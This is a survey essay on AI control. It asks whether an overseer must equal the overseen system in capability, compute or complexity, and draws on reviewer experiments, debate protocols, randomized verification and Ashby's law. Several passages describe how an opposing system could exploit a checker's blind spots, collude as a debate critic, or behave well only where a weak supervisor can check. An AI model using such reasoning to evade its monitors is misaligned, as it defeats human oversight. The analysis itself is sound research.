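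The reviewers spoiled correct answers at about the same rate whether the gap was wide or narrow, so that result doesn't show that models become worse reviewers as the gap widens. On questions that only the stronger model could answer alone, its right answer survived review 87% of the time in the far-apart pairs and 84% in the closer ones. But such questions made up 30% of the total in the far-apart pairs and only 14% in the closer ones.

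Stronger reviewers seem to do far better. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama 3.1 8B's answers in mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. But Qwen3-8B scored another 6.4 points higher when it answered the questions alone. Zhang and Shrestha therefore measure two gains:

*gain over the generator = final accuracy − generator's accuracy alone*

*gain over the stronger model = final accuracy − stronger model's accuracy alone*

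In this paper, only a gain over the stronger model counts as verification. If a stronger reviewer supplies answers it could have given without the generator, that counts as capability transfer. By this standard, stronger reviewers achieved verification in 1 of 48 cases.

A test of the parity claim needs this distinction because the first gain is biased in the claim's favour. With a stronger reviewer, it rose by 8.2 points for every 10 points of the reviewer's lead. Most of the gain came from the reviewer's own ability to answer the questions, so that figure alone doesn't show that good controllers have to be more capable than what they control. A reviewer that discards an answer and writes its own may produce a good answer, but it hasn't supervised the other model. A weaker controller can't succeed this way because its own answers are worse on average.

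When the reviewer is the weaker model, the generator is the stronger one, so the two gains are equal and the 8 improvements count as verification. Chance alone would produce about one such improvement in 48 comparisons. The 8 improvements are small counterexamples to the idea that a less capable checker can never help, although in 7 of them the models were within 7 points of each other.

Reviewers did poorly partly because they deferred to the other model's answer. On questions that the weaker model could answer alone but the stronger one couldn't, weaker reviewers gave the right final answer only 17% of the time. In the reverse case, stronger reviewers were right 40% of the time. Reviewers kept over 90% of these right answers when they read their own earlier answer instead of another model's, so a second look alone doesn't explain the errors.

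People do something similar. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 participants two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered once alone, then again after questioning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

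Under Zhang and Shrestha's measure, the 16-point rise is capability transfer from the model to the person, and the person's own judgment lowered the score by 4 points. Participants did check the model's answers to some extent, since they moved towards its answer less when it was wrong, and those who first read its arguments for both answers caught more of its errors. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model beat the model alone. They found that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

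### Does the checker have to be stronger?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a way to check a model's answer without having the checker answer the question itself. A second model reads the answer and computes how improbable each word is. Answers that the second model rates as more improbable are more likely to be wrong.

The measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this chance averaged 0.73. Using the first model's uncertainty about its own answers instead gave only 0.59, since a model can be confident and wrong.

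The checker's lead in accuracy made no detectable difference on MMLU (the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance). One of the best results, 0.90, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, a model of the same size. The same checker did worse, at 0.84, on a much weaker model from its own family, even though its lead was twice as large. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different developers make different mistakes, so each assigns low probability to the other's. A single capability score doesn't measure this kind of difference.

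On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, a larger lead did help (correlation of 0.63). A checker that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to notice when another model gets it wrong. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no clear trend.

All the checkers in the study were at least as accurate as the models they checked, so every capability gap was zero or negative. The results suggest that, on MMLU, a checker doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks, but they can't show whether a less capable checker would fail. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate, yet the surprise score for that pair was 0.42, worse than guessing. This is some evidence that equal accuracy isn't enough, at least for this method.

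### Weak-to-strong generalization

A weaker model can also act earlier, by training the stronger one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels produced by weaker models, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The strong student often outperformed its teacher, even though training rewarded it for copying the teacher's answers, including mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

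Burns and colleagues measured that part as the performance gap recovered:

*PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)*

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 70%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

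The ratio compares a student with its own best performance, so a student with a PGR of 1 can still be wrong a fifth of the time. The ratio is also unstable when the two models perform similarly, because the denominator is tiny. Gorbett and Jana use the same ratio to judge when to pass a question to a stronger model, and they leave out model pairs with small gaps for this reason.

Zeinalpour and Najafi studied mathematically how a student can beat the teacher it imitates. They used linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The teacher learns from noisy data, then labels m new examples, and the student learns only from those. The student misses the pattern if m is too small and also learns the teacher's errors if m is too large. In between, it can learn more of the pattern than of the noise. The values of m for which the student beats the teacher depend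 on the noise and on how the inputs vary together, and they can form two separate ranges.

The student in this analysis doesn't have to be more capable than its teacher to outperform it. Both can be the same kind of model, trained by the same rule. A high PGR therefore doesn't by itself show that a weaker party can get a stronger one to do what it wants, since some of the improvement may come from removing noise in the labels. The mathematics also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are random and that the student just fits the labels it receives. A student with a different goal could learn the labels and still behave differently wherever the teacher couldn't detect it.

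Some evidence supports that last worry. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong models behaved as intended on questions the weak supervisor understood, but stayed misaligned on those it didn't.

### Weak critics and weak judges

Jin and colleagues have the weaker model only comment on the stronger model's answers, for example by suggesting that the reasoning has skipped a condition, without labeling or judging them. The stronger model then revises its answer. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the strong model and a version about a quarter of its size as the critic, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions and from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a small Qwen model that solved 40% of them alone helped a larger one improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

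The strong model decided what to do with each comment, so a bad comment did less damage than a bad correction from a reviewer would. But the team never had the strong model revise without a comment, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without comments and on 90.8% with them. It still did so on 88.0% when the team reused the most harmful comment it could find for each task, which suggests that the second attempt itself helped. On the science questions, however, harmful comments eliminated the whole improvement.

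The team also trained strong models on the comments. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Before each round, a filter discarded every comment that hadn't led to a correct answer. Filtering this way requires the correct answers, so the weak critic was not the only supervisor.

In debate, a weaker model gets help from another model in checking a stronger one. The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and argue for it. In some trials, a second copy of the strong model then acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

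The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, the difference between them, and how much the critic improved the judge's score. That score averages how well the judge handled correct and incorrect answers.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gap | Improvement from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 points |
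| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Coding | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Coding | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | None detected |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 points |

The critic helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps but in only one of the three with narrower gaps, which someone who believes in parity would not expect. Five pairs on two kinds of task are too few to establish a trend, though, and the first result fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge simpler instructions.

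Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges nearly always checked. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did its own reasoning in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of its correct verdicts with one, instead summarising what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message made no measurable difference.

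In the successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic. That is a kind of capability transfer, this time from a copy of the strong model to its judge, and it works as long as the copy is honest. The critic could give its own assessment and was not instructed to defend a wrong answer. If it had colluded with the proposer, a judge that relied on it would have been less accurate than one working alone.

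### Honest mistakes, opposition and control

The stronger models tried to beat their checkers only in Engels and colleagues' experiment, and they did so because they were prompted to. In the other experiments, the stronger models' mistakes were unintentional. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but many of the models were commercial systems that outsiders can't retrain.

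Honest mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate ones because they aren't chosen to exploit the checker's weak points. Suppose a checker misses 5% of faulty programs. If an honest system makes its mistakes at random, about 5% of the faults get through. An opposing system that learns which faults the checker misses can produce only those, so nearly all of them get through, even though neither the system's benchmark score nor the checker's has changed. The checker's success rate on honest mistakes is therefore an upper limit on its success rate against an equally capable system that opposes it.

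Accuracy can also overstate or understate how well a checker controls a system. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to a program and 10 of them are harmful. A checker that approves everything is 99% accurate but stops none of the harmful changes. Another that blocks all 10 harmful changes and 190 harmless ones is only 81% accurate, but it lets through only the 800 useful changes. The weak reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's study had the harder job of producing the right answer themselves, so their failures don't show that they would have failed at deciding what to block. Elasky and colleagues come closer to measuring control when they report how often the judge approves wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the critic cut that rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

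Failures by weaker checkers don't confirm the parity claim either, because it covers every possible controller and a weak model may fail because of how it is used. Zhang and Shrestha also had both models in each pair answer independently and let a small statistical program choose between the answers. The program's only inputs were features such as the answers' lengths and each model's stated confidence. It did significantly better than the stronger model in 19 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none. On average it gained 1.2 points, whereas weaker reviewers had lost 1.6. It needed practice questions with known answers, but neither the program nor the weaker model was as capable as the stronger one. The models' scores were the same in both arrangements, so they can't explain why the program helped when review by the weaker model did harm.

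## Equal computing resources

Computing power could serve as the measure m. Unlike Elo ratings and Epoch's index, it has a true zero, so the ratio k has a clear meaning, and even a plug-in timer gets a value. But it measures how much work a program does, so a wasteful program ranks above an efficient one that gives the same answers.

"Equal compute" can also mean at least five different things.

| Quantity | What the parity claim requires |
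|---|---|
| Training compute | The controller's training took at least as many operations as the system's |
| Compute per decision | The controller spends at least as many operations on checking a decision as the system spent on making it |
| Total running compute | Over the whole period, the controller performs at least as many operations as the system |
| Memory | The controller has at least as much working memory as the system |
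| Elapsed time | The controller has at least as long for each decision as the system had |

A controller can be above parity on one of these and far below it on another. Suppose a language model with a trillion parameters proposes changes to a program, each 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and a model with 10 billion parameters guards it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so each change costs the larger model about 2 × 10^15 operations. The guard checks one change in 50 and works through 200,000 tokens per check, which costs 4 × 10^15. It spends twice as much as the system on each decision it checks, but only 4% as much in total. Its memory is about 1% of the system's, and so is its training compute if both models trained on the same text. If this guard succeeded, it would refute parity in training compute, total running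 compute and memory, but not in compute per decision. (Checking so few changes makes sense only if people can undo a bad one later.)

For AI systems in general, a timer that switches off an idle machine is a counterexample to the claims about training compute, running compute and memory. A fuse that cuts the power within milliseconds is a counterexample to the claim about elapsed time. Time is more of a problem for slow controllers, since a person who needs ten minutes to judge an action can't stop one that takes a second. If someone rents a large model to use as a controller, whether its training compute counts toward the controller's total depends on whether the model is considered part of the controller.

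Compute per decision is the most interesting of the five because it concerns whether checking work has to take as much compute as doing it.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a system multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and reports the result as C. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, or n³ in total. For n = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications.

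The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C with much less computation. The controller picks a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two lists match. Each of the three products takes at most n² multiplications, because it multiplies a matrix by a single list instead of another matrix.

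For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the controller gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from C, so it catches the error. With r = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) both times and misses the error.

The check misses an error with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check can pass only if the entries in row i, each multiplied by the matching number in r, add up to zero. Whatever the other numbers in r are, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes this sum by the nonzero entry, so the sum can't be zero in both cases and at least one of the two values exposes the error.

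Twenty rounds with fresh random lists take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, which is 0.6% of the system's compute, and miss an error with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. The controller's fraction of the system's compute is 60/n, so it falls below any positive k when n is large enough. Per-decision parity is therefore falsifiable, and it is false for this property.

The parity claim is about how much computation the two parties actually use, so a system that multiplies matrices by the schoolbook method is still a counterexample to it. This holds even though faster methods exist and nobody has proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes much more than n² steps.

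Freivalds' check also works against an opposing system, unlike a trained checker whose blind spots a system can learn. The bound holds for every C, provided the system commits to C before the controller picks r. If the system knew all twenty lists in advance, it could construct an error that cancels out in each. The controller therefore needs a secret source of randomness, which doesn't take much intelligence. However, the check can't make an unwilling system produce the right product. If G requires a correct answer and not just the absence of a wrong one, the controller has to get the product elsewhere or do the trillion multiplications itself.

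Random checks aren't always this powerful. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule violates one of 50 requirements, she has to check 48 to have at least a 95% chance of finding the violation, so she saves almost no work. Freivalds' check does better because one wrong entry among 100 million changes the result for half of all possible lists.

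Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person who does the checks. If she gets each check right 98% of the time and any failed check leads to rejection, a correct answer may have only a 67% chance of passing twenty checks. Extra rounds make a false answer less likely to pass, but they also make a correct one more likely to be rejected.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

Many problems, like matrix multiplication, seem to be easier to check than to solve. Discovering that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some searching, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can confirm this with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's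 length. Most computer scientists believe that some of these questions are much harder to answer than to check, but nobody has proved it.

Certificates are less helpful for showing that something never happens. One harmful input proves that a program is unsafe, but there may be no short certificate that all its inputs are harmless. Interactive proofs can verify some such claims by having a weak verifier ask a powerful but untrusted prover random questions.

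Suppose a program takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, so there are 2^30 (about a billion) combinations, and the prover claims that none of them makes the program misbehave. Let g be a formula that equals 1 for a harmful combination and 0 for a harmless one. The claim is that the values of g add up to zero. A method called the sum-check protocol lets the verifier test this without trying every combination:

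1. The verifier treats g as a polynomial, so that it has a value for any numbers and not just for 0 and 1.
2. The prover adds up g over the other 29 inputs while leaving the first one open. This gives a polynomial s in one variable, which the prover sends.
3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value s(r).
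4. They do the same for the second input, then the third, and so on. After 30 rounds every input has a random value, and the verifier computes g once at that point and compares.

If the claimed total is false, the true polynomial fails the check in step 3, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so the false polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value at r. The prover then has to defend another false claim, and the verifier detects the last one by computing g. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime above 10^18 and no input in g is raised to a power above 10, the verifier accepts the false total with a probability of less than one in 10^15. The verifier needs only 30 short rounds for this, although the prover has to work through a billion combinations.

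Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (1992) goes much further, showing that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Since the prover's advantage can be exponential, this kind of control doesn't require any fixed k above zero.

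Real provers have limited computing power, so later researchers designed protocols for delegated computation, in which the prover does little more work than the task requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a protocol that checks a computation of T steps using S units of memory. The verifier's time is roughly S² multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with T. For a computation of 10^12 steps in 1,000 units of memory, S² is only a million. Some protocols now in wide commercial use take the verifier even less time, but they are secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography, which puts an absolute limit on the system's computing power, however much the controller has.

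All these results assume that someone has defined the property formally. In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier must compute g at random numbers that don't correspond to any real input. If g includes a person's judgment of whether a contract clause is fair, the verifier can't do this, because there is no clause number 402.7 for her to judge. The problem isn't limited to this protocol, because IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary black box, and human judgment is a black box of this kind.

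### Adding an opponent

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems as a way around this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in the class P. If one system gives her a certificate, she can answer those in NP. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds and play perfectly, she can answer any question in PSPACE.

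One version works by repeatedly halving the disputed computation. Suppose debater A reports the result of a computation with a trillion steps, and debater B says it is wrong. A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. B then says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Because that step is part of the original computation, it can be a question for a person, such as whether a clause is fair.

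The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge gets the last step right. In practice, the honest debater might not have enough compute to refute a lie. In the protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2023, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps for a computation of T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited compute. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. This result counts against parity even if the honest debater is part of the controller, because the system can have far more compute than the judge and honest debater combined.

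However, the honest debater has to predict human judgments very accurately, and the computation has to be one that people could check by reading all of it. The 2023 paper also covers judgments that vary from person to person. In its example, a system reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study that it says has a clear flaw. It estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw, and if its opponent objects, human raters settle the matter. The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how far a small shift in people's answers can move the final result, and not on the length of the review. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million ratings for a single objection, though a tighter analysis might well reduce this.

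Even an honest debater with plenty of compute can face an obfuscated argument, one that it knows is wrong but whose error it can't locate. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can quickly verify that x isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater can't say which of the ten claims is false.

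*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover earns a reward only by correctly saying that a particular probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a one in ten chance of containing a factor, and a prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't exploit these estimates.

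For a true claim to win, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The effect may be at most ρ times the change. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, a quarter of those results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. In July 2026 the team published a corrected definition of stability because the old one had led to an error in the main theorem.

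The team describes the estimator's compute as "comparable to their dishonest opponent", but it can be a very large multiple of the opponent's. The multiple grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, which gives a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. It also grows with the square of the precision the estimator needs. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of argument, an honest prover may earn as little as 1/4^11, or about one four-millionth of a point, and the estimator's errors have to be smaller than that. So if the estimator counts as part of the controller, the theorem guarantees success only for a controller with more compute than the system. The judge alone needs very little compute. The theorem doesn't show that an estimator with less compute would fail, so it doesn't support the claim that equal compute is necessary either.

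Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two debaters may not have equal abilities, and that both may be untruthful. They use a single untrusted prover instead. Other researchers had proved that this fails for some computations that rely on a black box, because the result may depend on every one of the black box's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the answers never changes the result. If that fraction is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 human judgments, however many the computation uses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also relies on robustness.

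For robust computations, the verifier needs neither an equally powerful ally nor a formal definition of human judgment. But many safety questions aren't robust. If one malicious line in a 10,000-line program can cause a disaster, then changing the answer about that line changes the verdict. Debate can handle this case only if the opponent can find the line.

### Verifying every input at once

Other results seem to favour the parity claim because they show that checking a system can take a huge amount of computation. In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao argues that verifying a sufficiently capable system takes exponential time. The claims vary in strength between versions of the preprint, so the proofs are worth examining.

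The main one starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables. Yao constructs a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every input) that acts safely whenever the formula is true and unsafely whenever it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Deciding whether it is true for every combination is coNP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every question where each "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

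In a plain-language summary, Yao says that this applies to "any practical safety threshold", such as less than one error in a million. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−m, the rate when exactly one of the 2^m possible inputs is unsafe. For a threshold of one in a million, m can be at most 19, so the policy has at most 524,288 possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can test them all. For larger systems, a controller can test a random sample. If at least one input in a million is unsafe, the chance that 4.6 million random inputs are all safe is at most about 1%.

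Another of Yao's proofs uses a hidden trap that depends on a secret key, and Yao argues that detecting the trap would mean breaking the encryption. But the trap goes off for about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. A trap that went off for only one secret input in 2^100 would be a much better example, because random tests would almost certainly never find it. Yao also argues that the worst case is the right one to study because a capable system with bad goals will look for rare inputs where safeguards fail, which is a reasonable concern about an opposing system.

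Even so, worst-case hardness supports the parity claim no better than Rice's theorem does, because both limit strong controllers as well as weak ones. Suppose a system spends a million operations on each decision and has 2^100 possible inputs. Testing all of them would take about 10^36 operations. Neither a controller with the same compute as the system nor one with a thousand times as much could do this. The result is evidence that equal compute is insufficient for this kind of verification, but not that it is necessary.

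A controller may not need to verify the whole policy anyway. If the system makes a million decisions a year, the controller can check each one before it takes effect and ignore the inputs that never come up. For Yao's formula, each check costs about as much as the decision itself, which is affordable. (Checking a decision is also different from predicting it in advance, which is where the halting problem and the time hierarchy theorem apply.)

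Interactive proofs can also shift the computation to the system. Every coNP question is in PSPACE, so a polynomial-time verifier can check a claim that a policy is safe for all inputs if the prover has enough compute to prove it. In the sum-check example, only the prover had to consider a billion combinations. With 100 inputs instead of 30, no known general method would let any real prover do its part, however much compute the verifier had.

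### Properties nobody can define

Checking matrix products, factors and many other formally defined properties takes little computation. "This plan will do no serious harm" has no formal definition. A formal substitute for it can be easy to check but omit something important, just as a schedule can meet all 50 written requirements and still put the main speech at midnight.

Per-decision parity is an open question for such properties, because nobody has proved that checking for harm must take as much compute as planning it, or that a check using much less compute exists. Neither the theorems on debate nor the experiments with weaker reviewers settle the question. The theorems assume that people judge each small step correctly, or at least that their judgments define what counts as correct, and the experimental results depended heavily on how the researchers used the weaker model. Parity is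 still falsifiable, because a controller that used a tenth of the system's compute and stayed within an agreed failure rate would refute it for k = 1.

Even a weaker claim than parity, that the controller must spend enough compute to read the system's output, is false if taken literally. The timer works without reading anything, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can often decide a debate by reading a tiny part of it. For a computation with 2^30 logical operations, reading 33 bits is enough, 30 of which specify the location to check. They also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input.

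The claim becomes true but trivial if it means only that a controller must read whatever its decision depends on. That requirement applies equally to a person, a superintelligence and a lock that checks a four-digit code.

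## Equal model complexity

The parity claim is appealing partly because of the idea that simple things can't control complicated ones. But there are several measures of complexity, and they often give different results. A model's parameter count is the number of values that training adjusts. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Variety is the number of distinguishable states, disturbances or responses. The term comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and animals.

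The game-playing program AlphaZero has tens of millions of parameters, which it learned by playing chess against itself. Anyone with its training code, the rules of chess and the random seed could in principle reproduce every parameter, so its description length is at most the combined length of those three. Its variety on a typical turn is only about 30, the number of legal moves.

None of these quantities measures intelligence. A program that plays chess by examining every possible continuation takes a few pages of code, and with unlimited compute it would play perfectly. A table that lists a random legal move for each of a billion positions takes about 5 billion bits and can barely be compressed, but it plays terribly. A device that prints random 64-bit numbers has high variety, with 2^64 possible responses, but no ability.

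What these measures do have is theorems that set a minimum for any controller, and such a minimum is what the parity claim asserts.

### Requisite variety

The best known of these theorems is the law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table whose rows are disturbances, columns are responses, and cells are outcomes. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a response. In the simple case, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so giving the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

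Suppose there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses. Whatever rule the regulator follows, it must give at least one response to 8 or more of the disturbances. Those 8 have different outcomes, so at least 8 outcomes remain possible. With variety measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities), the law is:

*variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses*

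Here that is 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. Whether 8 is few enough depends on G, the set of acceptable outcomes.

| Acceptable outcomes | Fewest responses that could suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 |
| All 64 | None, because no regulation is needed |

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success. For example, a dial might have positions 0 to 63, where each disturbance moves it to a different position and each response turns it back by a fixed amount. If the eight responses turn it back by 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56, the regulator can always bring it to a position between 0 and 7. If they turn it back by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the regulator has the same variety but can't get a dial at 40 below 33.

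The dial is a counterexample to the parity claim if the claim means that a controller needs as much variety as the system it controls. When 8 outcomes are acceptable, 8 responses are enough to control 64 disturbances. The variety a controller needs depends on how many disturbances have to be distinguished and how many outcomes are acceptable.

Ashby applies the same limit to the information that reaches a regulator. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits per letter, which comes to 576,000 bits a day. The enemy's variety is 10 million bits a day, so the general can't respond to every manoeuvre. But if he only needs to stop the enemy from crossing a river, most of those manoeuvres don't matter, and 576,000 bits may be plenty.

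The law is weaker if outcomes can repeat within a column. If each outcome appears k times, the minimum number of outcomes falls from D/R to D/(kR), where D is the number of disturbances and R the number of responses. With k = 8, the regulator with 8 responses might be able to hold the dial at a single position. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. Its example is a bacterium with only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly, that still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. It therefore rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances.

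An off switch is the extreme case. Every cell in its column contains the same outcome, "off", so the law requires no more than one response. A filter on an AI's messages is similar. A model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible messages, but blocking any of them has the same result, since nobody receives it. The filter needs only two responses, to block or to pass. Choosing between them is the hard part, but variety doesn't measure that difficulty, because a filter that blocks messages at random has as much variety as one that blocks only the harmful ones.

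Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns only how a rectangular table can be filled in. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook effective controllers. No experiment could refute the counting argument, but applying it to a real controller also requires assuming that no single response works for several disturbances, and an off switch is a counterexample to that assumption.

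### Complexity at several scales

A total can also hide how a controller's responses fit together. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends Ashby's law to controllers with several parts. Its simplest example is a pair of on/off thermostats in two rooms.

In this case, complexity at scale 1 is the total information in the two settings, and complexity at scale 2 is the information they share. Suppose each room needs heat half the time.

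| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The rooms always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two thermostats that vary independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Two thermostats that always switch together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A pair of thermostats that always switch together has too little complexity at scale 1 to serve rooms with independent needs, while a pair that vary independently has too little at scale 2 to serve rooms that always need heat together. Both pairs have a total of 2 bits, so the total can't show which pair suits which building.

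For larger systems, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam cut the system into two groups of parts, then cut one group in two at each step until every part is alone. Complexity at scale 1 is the information in the whole system. Complexity at each larger scale is the information shared by the two groups that the next cut separates. They prove that if every part has a different response for each condition that requires one, the system has at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. This holds for any sequence of cuts, as long as the environment is divided the same way.

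They also prove that the complexities at all scales add up to the information in the parts taken separately, so a system can gain complexity at large scales only by losing some at small ones. For example, if seven people each have behaviour with 3 bits of complexity and all copy a leader, the group has 3 bits at every scale from 1 to 7. If they act independently, the group has 21 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. The independent group can deal with seven unrelated problems at once, but the group that copies a leader is better suited to lifting a heavy object together.

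Any parity claim that uses a single complexity score has a problem, because controllers can differ in which faults they can handle. If seven people each watch one copy of an AI system and act independently, they may be able to handle unrelated faults in different copies, but not a fault that requires stopping all seven copies at the same moment. One person with a master switch can stop all seven at once, but may not be able to handle unrelated faults in different copies.

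Like Ashby's law, the theorem can show that a controller will fail but never that it will succeed. It also counts only the conditions that require different responses. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops hitting a surface. Their combined pattern is very complex, but a roof keeps them out without responding to individual drops.

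### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers have an exact minimum for systems that drift away from their target unless something corrects them, such as a rocket that tends to tip over. In the standard model, a list of numbers x describes how far the system is from its target, and it changes at each step as follows:

*next x = Ax + Bu + w*

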